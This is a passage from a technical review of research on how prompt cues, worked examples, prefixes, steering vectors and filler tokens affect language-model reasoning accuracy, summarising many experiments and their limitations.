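The effect of the examples on accuracy depended on whether the models had been free to reason without them. When Ariel and colleagues asked for the final answer without ruling out reasoning, the examples lowered accuracy by 5.67 points. In their strict baseline, which left no room for reasoning, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.87 points. The examples seem to have improved direct answers slightly but taken away the larger benefit of reasoning.

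These were maths examples placed before maths problems, so a block of unrelated classification tasks might have a weaker effect. But TAPP's examples also give labels without reasoning, and they could reduce the accuracy of a current model that reasons unprompted for the same reason.

### Reasoning examples borrowed from another task

An alternative is a fixed block whose examples contain reasoning. Kojima and colleagues tried a simple version with text-davinci-002, placing worked examples for CommonsenseQA before maths problems. The table gives accuracy in percent.

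| Test | No examples | Examples from CommonsenseQA | "Let's think step by step" | Matching maths examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7 | 27.0 | 78.7 | 88.2 |
| AQuA | 22.4 | 31.9 | 33.5 | 39.0 |

The borrowed examples showed complete chains of reasoning, but they achieved only about 15% of the generic phrase's gain on MultiArith, compared with 86% on AQuA. Kojima and colleagues point to the answer format, since AQuA is multiple-choice like CommonsenseQA, while MultiArith requires a number. They take this as a sign that models use examples mostly to infer a format.

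The evidence for that explanation is weak, however. The borrowed examples helped almost equally on both tests, by 9.3 and 9.5 points. The contrast arises because the phrase helped much more on MultiArith. With one model, one source of examples and two tests, the comparison can't separate the effect of the format from that of other differences between the tasks. It does show that examples of reasoning in one subject don't always start useful reasoning in another.

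Larger recent models make better use of examples from other tasks, at least when a search program selects the examples for each question. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, tested 12 Qwen, Gemma and Llama models on five logic benchmarks and GSM8K, taking the examples for each benchmark from the others. Their prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning even without examples, so any gain from the examples was beyond what that instruction achieved alone.

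Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters gained 12.3 points on logic puzzles when given examples from a set of deductive proofs. When the search matched examples by meaning, this model lost accuracy in only 5 of 25 pairings of source and target, each time by less than a point. The 4-billion-parameter version was less robust, and maths examples lowered its accuracy by about 6 points on each of two deduction tests.

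How examples are selected could matter as much as model size. With examples from one of the deduction tests, the small Gemma gained 2.0 points on the logic puzzles when the search compared meanings, but lost 19.7 when it compared words. Liu and colleagues suggest that a good example repairs the structure of the model's reasoning, for instance by showing a kind of link the model had skipped. If so, a fixed block of examples would have to suit many structures at once, which is harder than connecting an instruction to a label, as TAPP's examples needed to do.

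Relevance also mattered when models predicted the properties of materials. *Verified experience improves materials prediction with large language models* (2026) compared prompts containing solved cases from related tasks with prompts containing cases from unrelated ones. Related cases reduced the error when the prompt also contained fixed background evidence about the domain. In most of the additional pairings, where the two tasks required different kinds of output, borrowed cases had no effect or made predictions worse.

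### Worked examples in newer models

Even worked examples from the right subject now help less than they did in 2022. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and other families on GSM8K problems, with Wei and colleagues' fixed arithmetic examples placed before them. In every prompt, they told the model to reason step by step and put its answer in a box.

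When Cheng and colleagues scored the number in the box, the prompt without examples did best. The standard scoring program instead took the last number in the output, which wasn't always the boxed one. The examples appeared to help under that program because they taught the models to end with the answer in the expected place.

They then damaged the examples to see whether the content mattered. Replacing half the tokens with "XXX" hardly changed the Qwen2.5 models' accuracy, and the largest sometimes did slightly better with the damaged examples. Older or very small models, such as Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, still gained from intact examples even with the corrected scoring. These models were probably less reliable at producing good intermediate steps on their own.

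Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples, and they found that a Qwen2.5 model paid little attention to them. One of their own results suggests that "ignore" is too strong. Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors on GSM8K without examples and 182 with eight, but only 91 errors were common to both. The examples changed the outcome on 183 of the 1,319 problems, correcting 92 errors and introducing 91.

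Base models still depend more on examples. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, finds that the quality and length of worked examples can substantially change scores on reasoning tests. Longer examples generally raised scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. But on harder problems, examples could limit how long the model reasoned, so its developers left them out and measured pass@k over many samples. Some base models could solve difficult problems this way, but GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much worse without examples.

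Worked examples can make reasoning models considerably less accurate. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five such models problems similar to the one they had to solve, with long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. On the 2025 AIME, a demanding maths competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three examples lowered accuracy by 4 to 8%.

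The models sometimes copied steps that didn't fit the new problem. In one case, both the example and the question involved the digits 1 to 8. The example split them into two groups with nearly equal sums, and the model did the same, although the question was about divisibility by 22. A fixed block of examples would seldom resemble the question so closely, so it might cause less of this copying. The models also failed to apply helpful methods from the examples.

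Wang and colleagues tested where the harm occurs by letting the model reason with one example in view, then removing the example before the model wrote its answer. Accuracy was higher than when the example stayed throughout, but lower than with no examples. The example therefore did some of its harm during the reasoning and some while the model wrote the answer. Results were better when the model first compared the example problem with the new one, extracted a general method and then reasoned without seeing the example's solution. With this procedure, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, rose from 34.0% to 48.0% on AIME, although the extra intermediate text may account for part of the gain.

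## How a prefix acts inside the model, and why its position matters

A language model processes each token using the tokens before it, but not those after it. This rule, called causal attention, determines what a cue can do in each position. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's internal state. The model can use that state when it processes later tokens, but those tokens can't change it.

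Suppose the cue "Work in small steps" precedes the question "6 trays of 12 rolls, 50 sold. How many are left?" The model processes the cue before it reaches the numbers, so the cue's internal states are the same for this question as for any other. They can't contain the product 72 or anything else about the rolls, but they can change how the model processes the question and the answer. If the cue moves to the end, the model processes the numbers exactly as it would without a cue, but the cue's states can now draw on the numbers and could hold the partial result 72 before the model writes anything.

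| Text the model is processing | Cue before the question | Cue after the question |
|---|---|---|
| The cue | Can't draw on the question | Can draw on the question |
| The question | Can draw on the cue | Can't draw on the cue |
| The answer | Can draw on both | Can draw on both |

The cue can make "First" a more likely start to the answer than "22", whether it comes before or after the question. But only text after the question lets the model do extra computation about the question. For this reason, a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected filler tokens at the start of a prompt to be useless.

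Placing a prefix before the input also has an advantage. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) replaces the words of a prompt with trained vectors, which it supplies at every layer. When the task was to turn restaurant data into sentences, vectors placed before the data scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts. Vectors placed between the data and the output scored 66.7 to 67.9, probably because they could influence only how the model processed the output. Because these vectors are fixed at every layer, the model can't use their positions to compute anything about the data, even when they follow it, as it can with ordinary words placed after a question.

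### When order changes the answer

The order of a prompt can greatly affect accuracy when the answer depends on a passage in the prompt. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 models with up to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about a passage. Accuracy averaged 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them, which was hardly better than with no passage.

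Ok and Lee found little support for two other explanations. One was that the passage-last format was unfamiliar, but five solved examples in that format raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The other was that the models failed to retain the options, but they could repeat the options at least as accurately as in the better order. The accuracy gap between the two orders nearly disappeared in models whose attention runs in both directions. It was 2.3 points for the Flan-T5 models, which process the whole prompt that way, and almost zero for BERT and its relatives.

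They then copied the options' internal states from the better order into the worse one, which raised accuracy by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points. Neither closed the 14.7-point gap, so causal attention may not be the only cause. Blocking the options' access to the passage in the better order lowered accuracy to 42.5%, well below the worse order's score, which suggests that the intervention itself reduced accuracy.

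When the models reasoned after "Let's think step by step", the gap halved to 7.5 points. The reasoning comes after the whole prompt, so the models can use the passage and the options together as they write it. Reasoning can therefore partly make up for a badly ordered prompt.

### The same cue in different places

A reasoning cue contains no facts about the question, so its position could matter much less than the position of a passage that does. Few experiments have varied the position of the same cue while keeping the model and task fixed.

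Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, tested how an instruction's position affects accuracy on AIME problems. They used distilled reasoning models, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate the output of its stronger model R1. The instruction began with "Let's think step by step" and also asked for the answer in a box. Moving it from after the question to before it changed accuracy by less than 2 points in every case. Accuracy was usually slightly higher with the instruction after the question, but rerunning an identical test could change an AIME score by up to 1.4 points, even though each score averaged 64 samples per problem.

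A larger comparison also found no clear effect of position on accuracy. Lavrenko (2026), in *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, gave seven instruction-tuned models 300 medical questions with an instruction to reason under eight headings, from the facts of the case to a final answer. Accuracy was 60.4% with the instruction in the system message, 59.6% with it just before the question and 60.6% with it after. Accuracy was 60.9% without the instruction, so the instruction gave no benefit that a better position could have increased.

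Position and repetition had more effect on how fully the models followed the procedure. With the instruction in the system message, 88.8% of responses passed automatic checks for all eight parts, compared with 92.6% when it came just before the question and 89.3% when it came after. With copies in the system message and after the question, 94.5% passed, but the models committed to an answer too early slightly more often, in 2.3% of responses compared with 1.5% with one copy.

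Yang and colleagues searched for phrases to put in each of two positions, with the instruction-tuned text-bison on the 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Each position did better on about half the tasks. The search found different phrases for each position, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position, but it gives no sign that either position is generally better.

None of these experiments used a base model that answers directly by default, which is the kind of model a cue can change most. The 2022 results with "Let's think step by step" therefore still lack a controlled test of the cue's position.

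Position matters greatly for text that states an answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model received a question, finished reasoning and a wrong answer. The model gave that answer in 2% of cases when it appeared under a "Context" heading before the question, and in 59% when it was the last step of the reasoning. Moving the answer also changed its role from background to conclusion, so distance from the end of the prompt may explain only part of the difference.

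### Reasoning that appears without a cue

If a cue merely makes reasoning more likely, the reasoning should already be among the continuations that the model considers plausible without one. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, looked for it there. Their method changes only how the program picks tokens:

1. The prompt contains the question in the plain form "Q: [question] A:", with no cue or examples.
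2. The program takes the ten most probable first tokens of the answer, where ordinary greedy decoding would take only the top one.
3. From each of these tokens, the model continues greedily, which gives ten complete responses.
4. The program finds the final answer in each response and measures the model's confidence in it.
5. It returns the answer from the most confident response. In a variant, it adds up the confidence of all responses that agree on an answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

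The confidence measure is

Δ = average over the answer's tokens of (p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely token at that point. If an answer has two tokens and the leading candidates are ahead by 0.90 and 0.98, Δ is 0.94.

One problem is to find the total price of 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. PaLM 2-L's greedy response was incorrect, giving "$60.00" with a Δ of 0.029. The response that started with the lowest-ranked of the ten first tokens began "We can calculate", worked through the discount and reached the correct answer of $64 with a Δ of 0.994. For 88% of the first 100 GSM8K problems, the most confident response contained reasoning.

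The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent for two base models.

| Method | Mistral 7B | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| Most common answer among ten samples | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| Ten first tokens, most confident answer | 25.1 | 63.2 |
| Reasoning cue, greedy decoding | 17.5 | 75.1 |
| Reasoning cue, ten first tokens, most confident answer | 40.2 | 78.6 |

Ordinary sampling gained much less because most samples began with a direct answer. The model's own probabilities didn't identify the good responses either. On the first 100 problems, choosing the most probable of the ten responses gave 37% accuracy, compared with 44% for greedy decoding and 72% for choosing by confidence.

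These results are good evidence that the base models could already reason about such problems, since no added text had shown or told them how. The results don't show that the models tended to reason, because the program forced unlikely openings and then selected among ten responses. The selection could have raised accuracy somewhat even without reasoning. The cue alone, with a single response, did better than this search on PaLM 2-L but worse on Mistral.

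The hidden reasoning was also limited. With PaLM 2-L, the method raised accuracy on a coin-flip task from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four. Wang and Zhou found that the model could produce correct reasoning when a solution took one or two steps, but began to struggle at three or more. On some synthetic tasks, such as working out who is lying, worked examples seemed to teach the model a procedure that a short cue doesn't contain, such as writing down the current state after every step.

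### What a prefix can't change

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, prove a limit on what any prefix can do within one attention layer. Let s_ij be the score that determines how strongly position i attends to content token j. The attention weight is

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_r exp(s_ir)

where the sum runs over all the content tokens. A prefix of one token adds a term to the denominator, but it leaves every numerator as it was. If the prefix receives a share α_i of the attention, the new weights are

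a′_ij = (1 − α_i) × a_ij

Suppose a token gives attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three words of the question. If a prefix takes half of the token's attention, the weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first word still gets twice as much attention as the second.

The layer's output at position i, which was t_i without the prefix, becomes

t′_i = α_i × v + (1 − α_i) × t_i

where v is a vector that depends only on the prefix. The prefix thus pulls the output in a fixed direction, and the question affects only how strongly. A longer prefix offers more directions, one for each of its tokens. Changing the model's weights has no such limit, because it can alter the scores themselves.

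Petrov and colleagues tested the practical effect of this using small transformers and trained prefixes. Trained prefixes are more powerful than prompts in words, because every prompt in words corresponds to some trained prefix, but not the reverse.

- **A new skill.** A model with one attention head learned to sort digits in ascending order, with 91% accuracy. Further training of all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a trained prefix achieved 0%. The model's attention still went to the smallest digits first.
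- **An existing skill.** Another model learned four tasks without any signal of which one to perform, so it did each about a quarter of the time. A one-token prefix for a given task raised accuracy on it to between 90% and 98%.
- **A combination of skills.** A deeper model had learned to sort digits and, separately, to add one to each. A prefix made it do both in sequence with 93% accuracy. For a task that required counting how often each digit occurred, the best prefix reached 1%.

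The number of trained parameters doesn't explain the failure at counting, because a small change to a model's weights, with exactly as many trained parameters as the prefix, achieved 92% on that task. In the model with four tasks, the prefix seemed to select which task the model performed. Without the prefix, the attention outputs didn't indicate which task the model would perform, but adding it made them form a separate cluster for each task.

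If large language models work similarly, a cue such as "think step by step" can easily select or combine ways of responding that the model has already learned, but it can hardly add a new one. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion from probability theory. It treats a trained network as a Bayesian predictor that uses the prompt as evidence about the current task. This evidence can shift the model towards tasks that its training made possible, but some target tasks require changing the weights.

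The theorem is much narrower than this conclusion. It holds exactly only where the layer's input from the content is unchanged, as in the first layer. The prefix changes that layer's output, which can then change the attention pattern in later layers. Ye and colleagues measured a small shift of attention from input to instruction with TAPP, which presumably arose in those later layers.

The theorem also does not cover ordinary words placed after the question, such as Kojima and colleagues' cue, because the internal states of those words depend on the question. It compares attention over the same content, whereas a reasoning cue leads the model to write new content, which it can then attend to when it answers. By taking several familiar steps, a model might therefore reach an answer that no prefix could make it give directly.

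Researchers disagree about how much the limit matters in large models. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) finds that trained prefixes change attention patterns considerably in large language models, and that longer prefixes change them more. It concludes that fixed attention isn't the reason such prefixes perform poorly. The finding is compatible with the theorem, since attention can move to the prefix itself or change in later layers, but it makes it less certain that results from toy models apply to large ones. Petrov and colleagues later showed that a prefix can make a transformer with specially chosen weights approximate any function from one sequence to another, though trained models are unlikely to have such weights.

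### Steering reasoning without words

A prefix acts partly by adding a vector to the model's activations, so researchers can try adding one directly. Such steering vectors can change particular reasoning habits. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), adding or subtracting them made distilled DeepSeek models backtrack more or less often, or express more or less uncertainty.

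Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested how much of a reasoning model's advantage they could give its base model in this way. They sorted the sentences of the reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 kinds of step, using a small network trained on that model's internal states. For each kind, they trained a vector that moves the base model towards the token the reasoning model would write next. They then ran the two models together and kept any next token that both predicted. When the models disagreed, they used the reasoning model's internal state to choose which vector to add, and the base model produced the token.

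The table gives accuracy in percent for the base model, the steered base model and the reasoning model, in that order, for five of the nine pairs. The Open-Reasoner-Zero models learned only through reinforcement learning, the R1-Distill models learned by imitation, and QwQ learned by both methods.

| Reasoning model | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | 51.9 → 68.1 → 74.7 | 39.1 → 55.2 → 58.6 |
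| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 69.5 → 95.5 → 97.2 | 61.1 → 81.8 → 95.8 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 74.0 → 73.5 → 90.8 | 66.5 → 68.1 → 93.4 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 69.4 → 78.4 → 97.6 | 61.0 → 66.4 → 97.5 |
| QwQ 32B | 69.7 → 77.9 → 97.9 | 60.9 → 66.3 → 98.3 |

Across three maths tests, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for the four pairs with reinforcement learning, while affecting only 5% to 12% of tokens. For the four distilled pairs, it recovered about 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly taught models when to use kinds of reasoning the base model already had, whereas distillation taught new kinds. They acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models could also mean their method failed to find the right vectors.

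Both the choice of vector and its timing mattered. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap in two model pairs with reinforcement learning. Choosing the kind of step at random recovered only 20% to 28%, and vectors in random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. Steering at random moments recovered 28% of the gap with the larger model, but made the smaller one perform worse than it did without steering.

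The steered model still depended heavily on the reasoning model, which ran alongside it and determined when to intervene. A fixed cue provides no such timing, so the model must determine when to check a result or backtrack. The base models also solved between a quarter and three quarters of the GSM8K problems without steering, so the experiment doesn't isolate the switch from direct answering to reasoning. On the harder maths tests, steering recovered only about half the gap for the two larger pairs with reinforcement learning, so it's still unclear whether that training also adds new abilities.

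### Prefixes during training

The limits on prefixes don't apply when a prefix is part of the training data, because training changes the weights. Developers usually delete stock openings such as "Certainly! Here's a step-by-step explanation" from fine-tuning examples. Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2026) tested this practice in *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?* by fine-tuning three distilled reasoning models on 1,000 GSM8K problems, adding one of five fixed prefixes to 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the examples.

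The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, improved its GSM8K score from 65.7% to 72.3% when every example had a prefix. The 7-billion-parameter model's score hardly changed, and the smallest model's fell from 55.0% to 51.7%. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the largest model's score fell by a point. Each score comes from 300 problems and a single training run, so the gain of almost 7 points is suggestive, but most of the other differences could be due to chance. In separate runs on safety examples, prefixes raised the largest model's share of safe responses to one set of jailbreak attempts from 60% to as much as 66%. The smallest model never rose above its starting score of 40%.

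Tomar and colleagues suggest that prefixes have a large influence because their words are hard to predict and therefore cause larger updates to the weights. Losses on prefix words were higher than average, but the experiment didn't vary the size of the updates independently of the wording.

### One prefix for every input

Some recent models replace written reasoning with a series of vectors that they compute for each question. *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (Lu, Li and Bian, 2026) examines LatentChem, a chemistry model that produces ten such vectors for a molecule before it answers. If these vectors contain reasoning about the molecule, replacing them with another molecule's should lower the model's scores.

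The replacement made little difference to scores, which stayed between 94.5% and 103.3% of their original values on six tasks that asked for an improved molecule. Using one fixed set of vectors, averaged over 40 other molecules for each task, also kept scores between 96.7% and 101.6% of the original on these six tasks and a seventh that asked for a description of a molecule. The original vectors contained readable information about the individual molecule, but the model got little benefit from it.

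Removing the vectors altogether changed the descriptions much more. With the vectors, 94.5% of responses went straight to the answer, which averaged 123 words. Without them, the model typically wrote five numbered steps and then an answer of about 17 words. The score for overlap with a reference description fell from 0.156 to 0.061, largely because it counted only the words in the answer. An AI judge that read the complete responses found no clear difference in chemical correctness.

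The fixed vectors therefore had the opposite effect of a reasoning cue, moving the model from written steps to direct answers. When Lu and colleagues varied the number of vectors, every description still contained written steps with two vectors, and none did with six. Blank vectors in the same ten positions did much worse than the fixed set, so extra positions alone weren't enough.

Lu and colleagues also trained new models on the same data with either input-specific vectors or one shared set. Both kinds of model correctly predicted the product of a chemical reaction in 77% to 78% of cases. The models with shared vectors could still have done computation specific to each molecule, because the vectors stood between the question and the answer, where later layers could combine them with the molecule in the question.

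## What the generated text contributes: computation and content

Text before an answer could help for two reasons. Under the computation explanation, every extra token, whatever it is, gives the model another position at which to work on the question. Under the content explanation, the words state a partial result or a related fact that the model then uses to reach the answer.

Researchers try to separate the effects of computation and content by replacing the reasoning with filler tokens, such as dots or counting, which take up space but have no relevant content. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly when it answers directly and 70% when it reasons first. Filler of the same length should also give about 70% if computation explains the whole gain, but leave the score at 40% if content does. A score of 50% would suggest the model can get 10 of the 30 points from computation alone.

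A low score with filler doesn't prove that computation was unimportant during real reasoning. Filler can disrupt a model trained on little of it, or change the style of its response. Relevant words also affect what the model computes at each position.

### Why filler is weaker than written reasoning

A model passes every token through the same fixed number of layers. A filler token gives the model another position to compute at in parallel, but it doesn't lengthen the longest chain of dependent operations. Filler therefore suits tasks such as adding 20 separate pairs of numbers, and is much less suited to applying a rule 200 times, each time to the previous result. When a model writes its own reasoning, the result from the top layer becomes a word that enters again at the bottom, so the next step can build on it.

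*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) analyzes filler tokens in terms of TC⁰, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. A transformer that answers directly can only solve problems in this class. Adding filler doesn't change that if the amount grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length, but a long enough chain of written reasoning can let the model solve problems outside the class. Filler may still help with problems inside the class that the model can't solve directly.

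In tests from 2023, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had done no better with filler than without it. Pfau and colleagues showed that transformers can benefit from filler. They trained a small one, with 34 million parameters and four layers, on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model is given a list of short digit strings and must determine whether any three of them add up to a multiple of 10 in every column. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits.

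With 12 strings of three digits, the model reached 100% accuracy when a row of dots came before the answer. Without dots it reached 66%, little better than guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data. The dots suit this problem because the model can use each one to add a different pair of strings, then check in the next layer whether a third string completes the sum.

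Learning to do this required special training in which half of the examples had the pairwise sums written out in place of the dots. A model trained only on examples with dots did no better than one without filler. Training on written solutions in which each step depended on the one before also failed to transfer to dots in eight of nine runs. Ordinary written reasoning mostly has this step-by-step dependence, so it was unclear whether large models would learn to use filler from ordinary text.

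### Filler in recent models

Some later models did learn to use it without training designed for that purpose. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 mostly easy competition problems, such as counting the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The prompt included ten solved examples and told the model to give only a number. Greenblatt also began the model's answer with "Answer:" so that it could not write out its reasoning first.

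Accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer. Using 300 words of placeholder Latin or repeating the problem five times also gave 51%, and repeated dots gave 50%.

The prompt explained that the filler would give the model extra space to process the problem, and a reader suggested that this explanation might itself have improved the answers. Greenblatt then varied the explanation and the filler separately.

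| Prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2 |
| Filler, with the usual explanation | 51.1 |
| Filler, with no explanation | 50.4 |
| Filler, described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1 |
| The usual explanation, but no filler | 45.8 |

The filler itself clearly made the difference, but it helped much less than real reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same problems when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, so filler produced about an eighth of the gain that reasoning did. The problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt couldn't rule out that filler helps only with the arithmetic.

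Many models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, showed no measurable gain. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 46.1% to 53.3% on the competition problems, but its accuracy on generated arithmetic fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler. Repeating the arithmetic problem raised accuracy to 68.3%, so the model could use extra positions on this task, and something about the counting sequence must have disrupted the model.

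Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found a similarly uneven pattern across 13 models. The table shows percent accuracy without counting and with about 100 tokens of counting, for some of the models that let them write the start of the answer.

| Model | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
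| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

Newer models can outgrow such tests. GPT-5.5 already scored above 98% on both tasks without filler.

Baherwani and colleagues also compared 17 kinds of filler, including number sequences, lists of animals and random tokens. The fillers' effects differed, though they should have been about equal if only the number of positions mattered. With Qwen3-235B, the kinds that lowered multiplication accuracy most when the prompt had no examples helped most when it had five or ten. Lists of words cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from about 90% to nearly zero, because the model wrote at length instead of keeping to the short answer format.

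Another experiment casts more direct doubt on the computation explanation. The researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, so the model couldn't use those positions to work on the question. Qwen3-235B still benefited from the filler on multiplication without examples, so in that setting the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention. A gain from filler therefore doesn't by itself show that the model used it to compute anything about the question.

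### Reading intermediate results from filler

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked for that computation inside two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They chose questions with a clear intermediate value. One asks for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, so the model has to recall 74 and 6 before it can answer 80. Others ask for a letter in the name of a city or an element, or give a chain of equations to solve.

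Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31.1% to 61.0% on the equations, but only from 21.1% to 24.1% on sums of two facts. Kimi K2's accuracy rose from 18.4% to 36.4% on the equations and from 27.3% to 35.6% on the sums. Filler before the question didn't help, as expected with causal attention.

Brauer and colleagues read the internal states with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a state from an earlier layer and shows which token that state makes most likely. For sums of two facts, the first value appeared at the early filler positions and the second at later ones. The total appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, the two facts were usually readable but the total was missing, so the model had apparently recalled both numbers and failed to add them.

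A value that can be read from the filler states might still have no effect on the answer. The researchers tested this with 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, copying the filler states from one question into the other. For instance, one question might add 93 to Mozart's age at death (35), and the other might add 93 to tungsten's atomic number (74). If the model uses the 74 in the states copied from the tungsten question, its answer to the Mozart question should move from 128 towards 167.

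With 100 dots, copying the states moved the other question's answer from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. In a separate test on sums of two facts, copying only the 12 positions where the first fact was most readable had 93% of the effect of copying all of them. These results are strong evidence that the filler positions held information about the particular question and that the model used it.

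The researchers also tried to recover the intermediate values without knowing them in advance. They collected the 50 tokens that stood out most across the filler and asked a second language model what the first had been thinking about. The second model's top two guesses included the correct values in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the task and the first model. These figures overstate what the filler positions reveal. When the researchers replaced both correct numbers in DeepSeek V3's lists with random ones, the second model still identified the correct numbers 39% of the time, presumably from the names of elements elsewhere in the list.

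DeepSeek V3 seemed to compute differently over filler than in written reasoning. When it solved the equations in writing, each value became readable just before the model wrote it. With filler, the values appeared in the same order of layers as in a direct answer, but spread over more positions. This fits the theory that filler widens a single pass through the model without deepening it. The comparison covers only one task, and all the tasks were chosen because they break down into simple values.

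### Factual questions with reasoning on and off

Extra computation helps with arithmetic, as expected, because arithmetic needs intermediate steps. But reasoning also helps with questions that need only one stored fact, such as who wrote a certain book, where there is nothing obvious to work out. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examines why reasoning helps with such questions.

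The experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning a user can switch on or off. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference between them comes from how the model uses those weights. The models answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a test of difficult facts, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions. The EntityQuestions set used four templates, which ask for a product's manufacturer, an artist's music label, a book's author or a person's spouse. The models had no access to search.

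For every question, the researchers sampled 100 answers in each mode and calculated pass@k for k up to 100. Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both datasets. The gain was often larger at high k than at k = 1, and in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled. If reasoning had only made already likely answers more likely, the two curves should have converged as k grew.

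To compare models, Gekhman and colleagues combined the whole curve into one number:

Ω = Σ_k k × (ON_k − OFF_k) / OFF_k ÷ Σ_k k

ON_k and OFF_k are pass@k with and without reasoning, and both sums run from k = 1 to 100. If reasoning raises pass@k by a fifth at every k, Ω is 0.2. Each term is weighted by k, so pass@100 counts 100 times as much as pass@1.

Ω was higher for the less accurate models, which the researchers take as a sign that these models contain more knowledge that doesn't appear in their answers. The measure may exaggerate this, because a model with a low starting score can reach a high Ω more easily. A rise from 10% to 15% counts as an improvement of 50%, but a rise from 50% to 55% counts as only 10%.

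Breaking questions into parts doesn't seem to explain the gains. In SimpleQA-Verified, 903 of the 1,000 questions are single-hop, meaning they need only one fact. Questions labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning didn't benefit more than the rest, although there were too few for a precise comparison.

The researchers conclude that reasoning brings out correct answers that are otherwise practically unreachable. The pass@k results support this, but they don't show separately that the model had stored each fact. The WikiProfile benchmark was built to test that. Reasoning might also improve pass@k by producing a wider range of guesses, some correct by luck, though this can't explain all of the improvement because accuracy on single answers rose too.

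### Repeating "Let me think."

Gekhman and colleagues tested the computation explanation on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They replaced each reasoning trace, the text the model had written before its answer, with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Accuracy on single answers rose from 0.206 without reasoning to 0.262 with the repeated phrase on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions.

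Pass@k was consistently higher when "Let me think." was repeated than when it appeared only once, with reasoning switched on in both cases. The researchers ran this control because the model might simply work better in reasoning mode, for example if it saw more training examples in that mode. Both versions used the same mode and the same words, so the extra length must have contributed.

On SimpleQA-Verified, performance generally improved as the input grew to 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. At every length, the model did worse than it did with its own reasoning.

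One question was when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, the model answered 2019. When it reasoned first, it only restated the question and planned a search it couldn't perform, but it then gave the correct year, 2018. It also answered 2018 after the repeated phrase, but gave a wrong answer after the single phrase. A single case with such a small difference could be chance, but it shows what the computation explanation would look like in practice.

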